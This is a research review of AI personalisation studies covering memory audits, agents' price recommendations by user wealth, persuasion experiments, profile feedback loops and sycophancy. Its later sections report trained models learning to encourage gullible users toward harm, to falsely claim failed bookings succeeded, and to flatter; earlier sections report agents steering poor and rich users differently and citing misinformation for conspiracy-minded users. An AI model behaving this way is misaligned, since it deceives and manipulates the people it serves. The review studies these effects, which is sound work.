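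These answers fit the personas well, but it is hard to tell from the study how large the effect is. ChatGPT answered most questions only once in each condition, and its answers to the same question vary anyway. When the researchers repeated a request for three news stories on another day, the same account received mostly different stories. They found no link between the personas and the choice of news.

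They also compared word overlap, dividing the number of distinct words two answers shared by the number of distinct words in either. The two answers to the Republican persona, one using memory and one using custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.23. The Republican and Democratic answers using memory had an overlap of 0.24. If the profile had strongly determined the wording, answers to the same persona should have been more alike than answers to opposite ones. Themes such as borders and local communities recurred across several questions, which is better evidence of an effect, but the researchers had to read the answers qualitatively to identify those themes.

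ChatGPT also treated the personas differently when storing their views. It saved "I support DEI programs" on the first attempt. After 20 prompts it still had not saved the opposite view, and it had often argued against it. It saved that view only when the researchers told it to remember. Each persona had only one memory account, so this difference may have been an accident of how the conversations went. Even so, the two accounts differed in more than the opinions saved to memory.

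### Sources that follow a single sentence

Separating a profile's effect from chance requires repeated answers and a proper control. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, provides both with TRACE, a framework for auditing agents (models that can use tools such as web search to carry out a task). He asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model searched the same set of ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory.

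Before each question, the model received a hidden message with one short memory about the user, or no memory. Some memories named a party or a favourite publisher. A placebo memory said that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. With ten conditions and ten repeats of every combination, there were 3,000 trials. Each trial with a memory had a matching trial without it, with the search results in the same order.

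The most explicit memory, which recorded that the user liked to read a certain publisher, had the strongest effect. That publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A user might well want this, but someone asking whether election fraud is likely would not necessarily expect a remark about their favourite newspaper to affect which evidence comes first.

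Party identity had a smaller effect. Hagar scored the first three citations from −1, if all leaned left, to +1, if all leaned right. A memory that the user identified as a Republican moved the average 0.125 to the right (95% interval 0.081 to 0.166), about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved it 0.035 to the left, which was not statistically significant compared with having no memory. All six models' first citations already leaned left, so they may have had less room to move further in that direction.

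The audit also found some limits to what models infer. College professors in the United States are disproportionately Democrats and real estate brokers disproportionately Republicans, but a memory of either occupation made no significant difference to the balance of sources. The houseplant memory also had no detectable effect, which suggests that when other memories did change the balance, their content mattered and not just their presence.

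The most troubling result came from a memory describing a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Averaged over the six models, this memory increased citations of the misinformation articles by 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for most of the increase, rising from 24% to 54% of answers (12 to 27 out of 50). The OpenAI models never cited these articles. An answer can cite an article to rebut it, so the figures measure exposure to misinformation, not endorsement of it. In either case, the user would see ordinary citations, with nothing to show what another user would have received.

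### Prices that follow the user's wealth

A personal agent may have much more information about a user than one sentence. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which agents recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The 32 personas, all called Alex, covered every combination of two levels each of wealth, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. For each task, every agent chose from the same 200 options at the same prices, and rich and poor personas made identical requests.

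The main measure was the average price of the five options an agent recommended. When agents could look up the user's profile, 8 of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable results. The gap for Claude Opus 4.8 was $198 for a flight from Denver to Chicago and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 and $122. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, had a gap of $14 for flights, but it often failed to look up the financial information.

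Access to personal information raised the average price of an agent's flight recommendations by $85 for wealthy personas and lowered it by $51 for poor ones, compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user. This gap alone doesn't show that the agent harmed anybody. Wealthier people may prefer direct flights and more comfortable seats, and people with little money may be glad to see the cheap options first.

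A price gap is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy personas and $128 to poor ones. That gap of $208 compares with $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so this is mostly a finding about one model. Priyanshu and colleagues report that the models seldom acknowledged the trade-off and usually did not mention that a cheaper flight was available. Giving a maximum price reduced the gap more than asking for the cheapest option did, bringing it close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

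The flight gap also appeared in trials where agents had an inbox of ten emails instead of a profile listing the user's wealth. One email was about a tax filing and mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or an annual income of $31,400. When agents could open all ten emails, the gap was on average about a third as large as with direct access to the profile. It was sometimes larger when they could open only two. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was $248 with two emails and $59 with ten. The researchers suspect that agents opened the financial emails first and that reading the others diluted the effect.

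Blocking access to the profile's financial attributes nearly eliminated the gap. Blocking only employment raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, possibly because the model then gave more weight to the financial information that remained. A user who hides their job title but not their finances could therefore widen the gap.

These were invented people with very clear signs of wealth or poverty, and each made a single request. Real inboxes are messier, so the effect could be smaller. But the agent that was supposed to act for the buyer selected the more expensive options without any seller or advertiser arranging for them to appear.

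### Inferring traits without a stored profile

When an agent reads an inbox, a log records which emails it opened. A model can also infer something about a user from the wording of a single message, which leaves no such log. Someone who asks how to "sort out my super before I retire" is probably Australian and probably not a young adult. Even if the user has turned off memory and the profile pₜ is empty, the response can depend on a guess about the user that the model makes from the prompt xₜ.

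A model can guess a user's trait without stating it in the answer. As the model processes text, it produces numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait such as age group from these activations, using conversations where they already know the user's trait. If the probe can then predict the trait in new conversations, the activations contain information about it.

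Yida Chen and colleagues applied this approach to an open model in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They found signs of what they called a user model, with estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and displayed these estimates next to the chat. People could also change the estimates and see how the answers changed. Changing the estimates matters because information can be present in the activations without affecting the response. To find out whether the model uses its estimate of someone's age, researchers have to alter the estimate while keeping the user's words the same.

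Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also describe an experiment in which Neplenbroek and colleagues held synthetic conversations containing stereotypical hints about age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, then examined how the model represented the user internally. Such hints can easily mislead the model. If a grandmother asks about a video game for her grandson, the model may represent her as a teenager, and she has no memory entry to correct.

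In the flight experiments, GPT-5-nano retrieved the user's financial details, but the flights it recommended to rich and poor personas differed in price by only $13. An inference about the user therefore does not always lead to a different answer, and finding such an inference inside a model is not enough to show hidden personalisation.

### A privacy score that could reward silence

Developers can make hidden personalisation more common by penalising only the kind that users can see. This could happen with the benchmark in *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). It has 150 synthetic users with 12 weeks of activity each, based on patterns from a commercial service platform. The 143,008 records cover clothing, food, housing and travel. Nineteen models answered 300 questions about topics such as hotel bookings and train tickets, and GPT-5.1 graded how well they personalised the answers.

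GPT-5.1 also gave each answer a privacy score from 1 to 5, meant to penalise answers that would make users uncomfortable. It marked answers down for summarising too much of the user's behaviour, showing irrelevant data from other parts of their life, citing precise times and places, or drawing conclusions about their personality or values.

Suppose two assistants see the same records and both recommend a quiet, expensive hotel near the station. One explains that the user usually travels for work, tends to pay for comfort and seems to dislike noise. The other gives only the hotel's name. The first assistant would probably get a lower privacy score by these criteria, although both used the same information in the same way. Its explanation also lets the user object that their last trip was on expenses and this one is not.

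An assistant trained to maximise this score could learn to leave its generalisations about users out of its answers and still act on them. The scoring rules suggest this, but the benchmark has not demonstrated it. The personalisation grades could also have the opposite effect, because personalisation is easier to recognise when an answer explains how it fits the user's habits. Six models scored above 3 for both personalisation and privacy, so the two goals are at least partly compatible.

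The privacy criteria address a real problem. A hotel recommendation that mentions where the user was last Tuesday evening is unpleasant, and anyone looking at the screen can read it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that assistants control which information they use and how explicitly they reveal it. But the privacy score measures only what appears in the answer.

PRISK's measure of irrelevant personalisation has the same weakness, since it also rewards leaving out remarks about the user. PRISK's other measures partly make up for this because they can detect missing options and a shift towards the user's opinion even when the answer never mentions the profile. LUNAR could similarly check whether removing the records changes the recommendation, and then credit answers that briefly explain the change.

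### A paired-profile test, with numbers

That check is a form of paired-profile test, in which a tester sends the same prompts with different user profiles attached and compares the answers. In the loan example, the tester could use 200 questions that ask an assistant to choose between a shorter loan and a longer one with more total interest. The tester sends all 200 with the profile "anxious about money, easily reassured", and again with "confident about money, checks the figures". Everything else stays the same, including the model version and the order of the two loans.

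Suppose the assistant recommends the costlier loan 62 times with the first profile and 38 times with the second. The rates are 31% and 19%:

difference = 62/200 − 38/200 = 0.31 − 0.19 = 0.12

The difference is 12 percentage points. It would not be exactly the same in another run, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary. If the answers are independent of one another, it is:

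SE = √(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.19 × 0.81/200) ≈ 0.043

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 3.6 to 20.4 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the effect could be fairly small or quite large.

This formula does not account for the two sets using the same questions. Counting the questions on which the recommendation changed is usually better. If 40 questions led to the costlier loan only with the "anxious" profile, and 16 only with the "confident" profile, the difference is still 24 out of 200. The standard error falls to about 3.6 points, because the comparison no longer includes variation between easy and difficult questions.

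But repeating a question doesn't add a new situation to the test. Twenty loan questions asked ten times each also give 200 answers, but odd results on just two or three of the questions could produce much of the gap. Priyanshu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole personas when they calculated their intervals, keeping each persona's 20 trials together.

Running all 200 questions twice with the same profile is the basic control for random variation. If the true rate of recommending the costlier loan were 25% both times, the two runs would differ by less than about 8.5 percentage points in 19 out of 20 comparisons. A gap of 12 points between identical profiles would suggest that something else had changed, such as the model version. Mixing the order of the runs also helps, so that an update halfway through the test does not affect only one profile.

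Two more conditions help interpret the result. A run with no profile shows which profile changed the recommendations. If the assistant recommended the costlier loan 38 times without a profile, the "anxious" entry probably raised the number; if it did so 62 times, the "confident" entry probably lowered it. A run with an irrelevant profile, such as one about Hagar's houseplant, shows whether any personal information at all would have had the same effect.

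Even a well-run test can show only that the profile changed the recommendations, not which word was responsible or how the model used it. "Anxious" and "easily reassured" would need separate tests. It also doesn't show that the costlier loan was a bad recommendation, since some people need the lower monthly payment. To judge that, the prompts would have to include what each borrower can afford. Testing whether people would follow the recommendation requires human participants.

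The test also counts only what the researchers chose to measure. An assistant could recommend the same loan to both users but tell only one of them about the extra £600 or so in interest, and a count of recommendations would not show this difference. Somebody would also have to check whether the answers mention the profile's role to find out whether the personalisation was hidden.

The test can also find no difference when the profile does have an effect. With 200 questions per profile, it would often miss an effect of four points. Detecting one in about four out of five attempts would take roughly 1,800 independent questions per profile at these rates. On a service with millions of users, a four-point effect could still change many recommendations.

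Finally, whoever runs the test needs to control the profile. Hagar could set every memory because he ran the agents himself, whereas Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had to get ChatGPT to save the views they wanted to study. A company can run the test on its own system with the profiles it stores. An individual user can ask the same question with memory on and off, but two answers are too few to distinguish the profile's effect from ordinary variation.

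## Does a profile give a chatbot more influence over people?

Several experiments have compared chatbots with and without a profile to see whether the profile changes what people think or do. So far, profiles have made little difference to political opinions, and no detectable difference to how close people feel to a chatbot. One experiment found a larger effect on a choice between similar options. Chatbots can also be quite persuasive without a profile.

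### Political opinions

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 on American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

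When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81.2% higher (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than when the opponent was a human who knew nothing about the participant. This comparison can't show how much the personal information contributed, because the opponent also changed from a person to GPT-4.

An 81.2% rise in the odds is also smaller than it sounds. If 40 out of 100 people finished above a given point on the scale after debating a human, the odds would be 40 to 60, and raising them by 81.2% would bring the number to about 55. The paper also reports that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644.

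Comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of the profile. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is a 48.7% rise in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The profile could therefore have had no effect, or it could have more than doubled the odds. The correction advises caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation. Human debaters who received the same six facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

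*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* quotes the 81.2% figure without its baseline, straight after a sentence about influence being "individualized during the exchange". A reader could easily think it measures the effect of the personal information. The article sensibly warns against applying the figure to health advice.

A much larger 2025 study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, estimated the effect more precisely. Almost 77,000 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with a control group. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22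 to 0.64), about a twentieth as much.

The researchers personalised in three ways. In the simplest, the model's prompt included the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details. They also trained a reward model on the same data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. None of these methods added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the models had larger effects:

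| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, averaged over the three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks persuasive replies, on open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

These figures come from different sets of models, so their exact order is uncertain, but personalisation clearly had the smallest effect. Half a point could still matter in a close vote, but a campaign could gain several times as much, without collecting any personal data, by telling the model to use more facts. Those facts might not be true, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

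An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage in having GPT-4 tailor messages to people's personal attributes, even when it used more attributes. This may be because the best argument for a policy works on nearly everybody, or because GPT-4 was wrong about what particular groups believe, so its tailored messages did not fit them. When other researchers warned against reading too much into the null result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected later work to find some effect. The 0.43-point advantage suggests they were right, although it is small.

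### A choice between similar options

People are less settled on many of the decisions they bring to a chatbot than they are on their politics. In June 2026, ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested how personal information can affect a financial decision. They asked 240 American adults with some experience of the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. They hid the companies' names and chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order.

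Each participant then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. The participant then ranked the companies again. The model always used the same evidence and followed the same stages of argument. For half the participants, it also adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values, using details such as age group, occupation, household income and location. In these conversations, it was told to mention at least one concrete fact about the person's life in every reply. For example, it might explain to a saver in their fifties why a company's debts matter in the years before retirement.

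Of the 120 people who received tailored arguments, 71 (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 (35.0%) of the 120 who did not. Most of the extra changes went in the model's direction. The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move, so swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2 and the largest possible distance is 4. On average, people moved 1.48 towards the model's ranking with tailored arguments and 0.98 without. The difference equals one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people.

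Rahman and colleagues registered their plan for the experiment before they saw the data, so they couldn't pick out whichever outcome looked interesting. The effect on rankings also remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. But participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. For the company that the model ranked first, this rating rose by 16.0 points without tailored arguments and by 17.5 points with them, a difference well within chance. Participants were not investing their own money, so the experiment shows that people rearranged a list, which is weaker evidence of influence than a purchase.

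In the experiment, GPT-5.4 also matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to some people's personalities, as measured by a questionnaire. A larger share of them changed their ranking (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction. A chatbot may have less influence when it adapts its style to the user than when it argues from the user's circumstances, and adapting its style may have no effect at all.

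This personalisation was not hidden. People who received tailored arguments gave much higher ratings when asked whether the recommendations drew on information about them, and they reported feeling more influenced, but they still changed their rankings. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's personalities remained more persuasive even after the researchers disclosed the tailoring. Telling users about a profile lets them object, but it may not reduce the profile's effect much on those who keep reading.

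### Closeness, reliance and disclosure over five days

Both results come from single conversations with a model that was defending a position. An assistant with memory usually talks to the same person many times, mostly without trying to persuade them of anything. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, came closer to these conditions. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days, on topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

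The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three groups. In the control group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In the memory group, it received a summary of the previous days' conversations. In the survey group, it received a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire about their demographics, personality, life events, values and hobbies. Participants in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot seemed to know them.

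The preregistered results were mostly null. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. On a seven-step scale, average closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The gap of 0.06 between survey and control has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.3. A large effect over five days is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The groups also showed no detectable differences in how intimate people rated their conversations or in whether they regretted what they had shared.

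To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised them money for each one that was physically possible. A panel showed 20 suggestions from an AI, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. However, everybody saw the same suggestions, so the task measured whether trust built over five days carried over to an unrelated task, not whether people follow bad advice that a chatbot has fitted to their lives. Some of the researchers' judgements about what was impossible were also doubtful. For example, they counted replacing a compass needle as impossible, but a straightened and magnetised paperclip can do this.

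The main exception among the preregistered outcomes was comfort with asking other people for advice. After five days, participants in the control and memory groups reported less comfort with asking human experts, but participants in the survey group did not. The group with the richest profile therefore had a better result. This finding is somewhat less secure because the researchers had planned a separate analysis for each type of adviser but replaced these with a single joint one.

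The other differences were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to act on the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know about them so soon. That could explain the result in the survey group, but the memory group's chatbot had no earlier session to draw on.

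A likelier explanation for the memory group is that its chatbot had different instructions from the start. Both personalised chatbots had a long list of rules for tailoring their answers, which the control chatbot lacked, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for the gap. The published instructions also told the personalised chatbots, but not the control chatbot, to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. The difference on the first day is therefore not good evidence about profiles, and it shrank over the following sessions.

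The researchers used a Gemini model to count how often people revealed a feeling, an opinion, an experience or a fact about themselves. The count rose in every group, by about 0.16 per session in the control group and about 0.25 in the memory group. Memory is a plausible cause of the faster rise, because a fixed difference in instructions would more easily explain a gap on the first day than one that grew over time. But the overall gap between the two groups, 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, was not quite statistically significant after correction. If the effect is real, users gradually give a chatbot with memory more information to remember, even though they do not rate their conversations with it as more intimate.

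People in the memory group also accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more out of the ten plausible paperclip uses. Accepting good suggestions isn't over-reliance, and with this many exploratory tests, a few such differences would appear by chance.

An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, also gave some chatbots access to past conversations. This had no detectable effect on how much people enjoyed the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. Google and other companies sell assistants with memory, so they have an interest in null results, but these two trials had roughly similar findings.

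### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points, and Rahman and colleagues found a difference of 1.5 points that could easily be zero, so the two studies are compatible on that kind of measure. The striking result from Rahman and colleagues came from rankings, where a small push can swap two options that somebody considers nearly equal. For example, a user who slightly prefers the three-year loan might switch to the five-year one. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

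The studies also differ in what counts as having no profile. In the stock experiment, every version of the model received the participant's initial ranking and their reasons for it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted very similar information as personalisation: a person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. People also reveal things about themselves in any conversation. A model that has just been told why somebody opposes a policy can answer that objection without knowing their age or job. Perhaps demographic details add little in politics because the conversation already supplies most of the useful information.

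How a chatbot uses a profile probably matters as much as what the profile contains. The survey group's profile in the Google DeepMind trial was far richer than Salvi and colleagues' six facts, but the chatbot was told to use only relevant details, to use them subtly, and to let the user guide the conversation. It also wasn't trying to sell anything. In the stock experiment, GPT-5.4 had to bring up the participant's life in every reply to support a conclusion it had been given beforehand. A profile seems more likely to increase influence when the chatbot has a goal separate from the user's, which makes Rahman and colleagues' result more relevant to a sales assistant than to a tutor.

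The trial lasted five days, which is long for an experiment but short compared with the months or years that people now spend with the same assistant. Closeness was still rising when the trial ended, and the data don't show whether the groups would have separated later.

### Emotional tactics with and without a profile

A chatbot can put emotional pressure on people without having a profile of them. A companion app, which talks with users as a friend or partner would, could answer every user's goodbye with "Leaving already?", and this might well keep people talking.

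Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Genç and colleagues in which chatbots with different personalities talked to people about giving to charity. The pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse and less attached to the cause. People who felt worse tended to give more, possibly to relieve the feeling, although the chatbot's personality did not reliably change donations overall. The experiment varied the chatbot's own manner, so this was an emotional tactic without personalisation.

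Flattery is also common without a profile. In research by Cheng and colleagues, which both *Tailored to you* and *Annie, Are You Okay?* discuss, chatbots that took the user's side in personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to act constructively towards the other person.

A profile could make such tactics more precise. An app that had stored "lonely since the divorce" could save its saddest goodbye for evenings when that user was likely to be alone. Whether this would work better than using the same goodbye for everybody is an open question, and the experiments above don't settle it. Their profiles contained what people had said about themselves, mostly in questionnaires, and Akbulut and colleagues told their chatbots not to speculate beyond that information. They also changed the instructions after a pilot study in which the chatbot sometimes made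 conversations more emotional than necessary, so the trial tested profiles in a chatbot that was trying not to stir up feelings. Its null result for closeness is weak evidence about an app that tries to stir them up, or about the effect of a label such as "easily reassured" that a system has inferred by itself.

### What satisfaction scores would miss

If a company added tailored arguments to its financial assistant and its users reacted like the participants in the stock experiment, user ratings would not reveal the assistant's increased influence. The share of participants who changed their ranking was 24 percentage points higher with tailored arguments, but their ratings of the assistant were similar. They rated the quality of the responses at 5.92 out of 7 without tailored arguments and 5.86 with them, and their likelihood of coming back at 5.38 and 5.29. Ratings for correctness, intelligence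 and two kinds of trust were also about the same. Likeability dropped slightly, from 4.19 to 4.00 out of 5, which could be chance.

With 240 people, the experiment could have missed small differences in these ratings. For six of the seven ratings, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations, but they chose that threshold after collecting the data.

Complaints would probably be even less informative than ratings, because users can't complain that a profile changed their decision unless they know what they would have decided without it. Disagreeing with the advice didn't protect people much either. Participants whose initial ranking was furthest from the model's tended to consider its advice less correct, yet moved further towards it. This is partly because they had more room to move, but it shows that advice can have a large effect on a person's decision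 even when they give it a low rating.

High ratings can also be misleading. Rahman and colleagues point out that people in Cheng and colleagues' research trusted and preferred the flattering chatbots, even though the advice led to less constructive intentions. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would have judged the flattering chatbots better.

One survey question did detect the effect. When asked how much the model had influenced their decision, people who received tailored arguments gave an average of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. The question would be easy to add to a feedback form. But people who get good advice should also report being influenced, so the answers can't show whether the influence was welcome or in which direction it moved the decision.

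A more direct method is to assign the profile at random and ask people for their choice both before and after the advice. In the loan example, the company would ask which loan the user was leaning towards, give the advice with or without the entry "anxious about money, easily reassured", and record the final choice. About a hundred people in each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the stock experiment. As in the paired-profile test, detecting a small effect takes far more data. The company would need roughly 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 39%.

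## What happens when profiles are updated from the behaviour they shaped?

Most of the experiments on influence used fixed profiles, but an assistant with memory keeps revising its profile, partly from the user's reactions to responses that the profile has already affected. This creates a feedback loop. Suppose the entry "easily reassured" leads the assistant to open its loan comparison with comforting words, and the user thanks it. The system takes the thanks as more evidence that this person likes reassurance, and the assistant offers more of it next time. The user might have been just as thankful for an answer that began with the total interest, but the assistant never tried one.

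### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how far such a loop can go. Suppose the profile contains a value p, from 0 to 1, for how much a user wants reassurance when asking about money. The true value is 0.2, so the user wants a little comfort and mostly wants the figures. The system can't observe this directly. It sees only a signal, such as how warmly the user responds to comfort, and the signal gets stronger when the assistant offers more comfort:

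signal = 0.2 + 0.6 × pₜ

After each conversation, the system averages the old value with the signal:

pₜ₊₁ = (pₜ + signal) / 2 = 0.1 + 0.8 × pₜ

Suppose the profile starts at the correct value, 0.20. The first signal is 0.32, and averaging the two moves the profile to 0.26. The next signal is 0.356, which moves the profile to 0.308. Each update covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the profile is about 0.47 after ten conversations. At 0.5 the signal is also 0.5, so averaging no longer changes the profile.

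A profile that started at 0.8 would fall to the same resting point. If the user deleted the entry, setting its value to 0, the value would rise to about 0.45 after ten more conversations. The error is hard to notice because at the resting point the profile predicts the signal perfectly. A company that checked its profiles against users' behaviour would find no discrepancy, although the stored value is two and a half times the true one.

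The multiplier, 0.6 in this example, measures how strongly the profile affects the signal. For any multiplier m below 1, the resting point is 0.2/(1 − m), which gets larger as m approaches 1. When m is 1, every update adds 0.1 and the value never settles. When m is above 1, each update adds more than the last. A real system would probably cap the value at 1, but then the profile would stay at the cap.

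Developers could change the update in several ways:

| Change to the system | Resting point if m = 0.6 | Resting point if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | None (rises by 0.10 each time) |
| Decay: reduce the value by 10% after each update | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Random exploration: ignore the profile in a quarter of conversations | 0.36 on average | 0.80 on average |
| Subtract the profile's own effect from the signal | 0.20 | 0.20 |

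Decay removes old information from a profile, which suits temporary states such as moods better than lasting facts such as a peanut allergy. It also pulls the value towards zero whether or not there is a feedback loop. If the profile had no effect on the signal, 10% decay would still leave the value at 0.16, which is too low.

Random exploration also reveals the loop, because at the resting point in the table the signal would average 0.2 in the conversations that ignored the profile and about 0.42 in the others. If the system updated the profile only from the conversations that ignored it, the value would settle at 0.2, but the system would learn from only a quarter of the data. Some users would also get less suitable answers when the system ignored their profiles.

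Subtracting the profile's own effect works best in this example, but only because the multiplier is known. If the system estimated it as 0.5 instead of 0.6, the profile would settle at about 0.22, which is still quite good. A cruder method is to ignore reactions to anything the assistant brought up unprompted, such as thanks for comfort the user hadn't asked for. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem as deciding whether a new observation should revise the stored description of the user, leave it unchanged, or be kept separate.

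### One account or millions

The loop in this example runs within one account. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes such a system, in which a language model writes a user profile and keeps refining it from new conversations. The paper justifies the design with research showing that everyday language reveals fairly stable aspects of people's personality and how they like to communicate. But when someone talks to an assistant that has already adapted to them, their language also reflects what the assistant said.

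A similar loop can occur within one long conversation, even without stored memory. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual account, points out that a model's earlier replies stay in its context, so its guesses about what the user wants become part of the text it reads next. As the user's corrections refine these guesses, the model seems to understand the user better, but its answers depend less on what the user has just asked.

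Training creates another kind of loop. Many people rate an assistant's answers, the developer trains the model on those ratings, and people then rate the new model's answers. In the notation used earlier, memory changes the profile p, but training changes the assistant f. The effects can therefore reach people who have turned memory off or never rated anything, and deleting a memory entry doesn't reverse them. A habit can have a large effect on this loop when millions of users share it, though one person's politeness has almost none.

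*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains how training amplifies people's preference for agreement. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices gives such answers higher scores. The assistant then learns that agreeing reliably scores well, whether or not the user is right.

Selecting among several drafts has a similar effect, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the selection pressure grows with the number of drafts. Suppose 20% of an assistant's drafts agree with a user's mistake, and the reward model always scores those highest. If the system writes four drafts and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance that it agrees with the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real reward models favour agreement less consistently, so the increase would usually be smaller.

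### Learning which users to flatter

Training on many people's ratings can still lead a model to treat some of them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the simulated users were tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and the others preferred sensible advice.

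Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them and to give everybody else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation started with a description of the user, which was in effect a user profile. The researchers had asked for descriptions of susceptible users that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target these users when the descriptions did not say that they were gullible.

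After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests did not resemble conversations with those users. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data was somewhat more effective. But in a ticket-booking task, the chatbot trained with the filter learned to talk people out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to hide booking errors by claiming that the booking had succeeded.

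The researchers designed the ratings so that susceptible users would give harmful answers good ratings. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings can affect a model, not how often real people give them, though it is plausible that a small minority would reward bad advice. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and results could differ for today's much larger models.

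Meta has since trained on ratings from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the "Love" reactions that people can leave on answers from Meta's chatbot, and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the Love score a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

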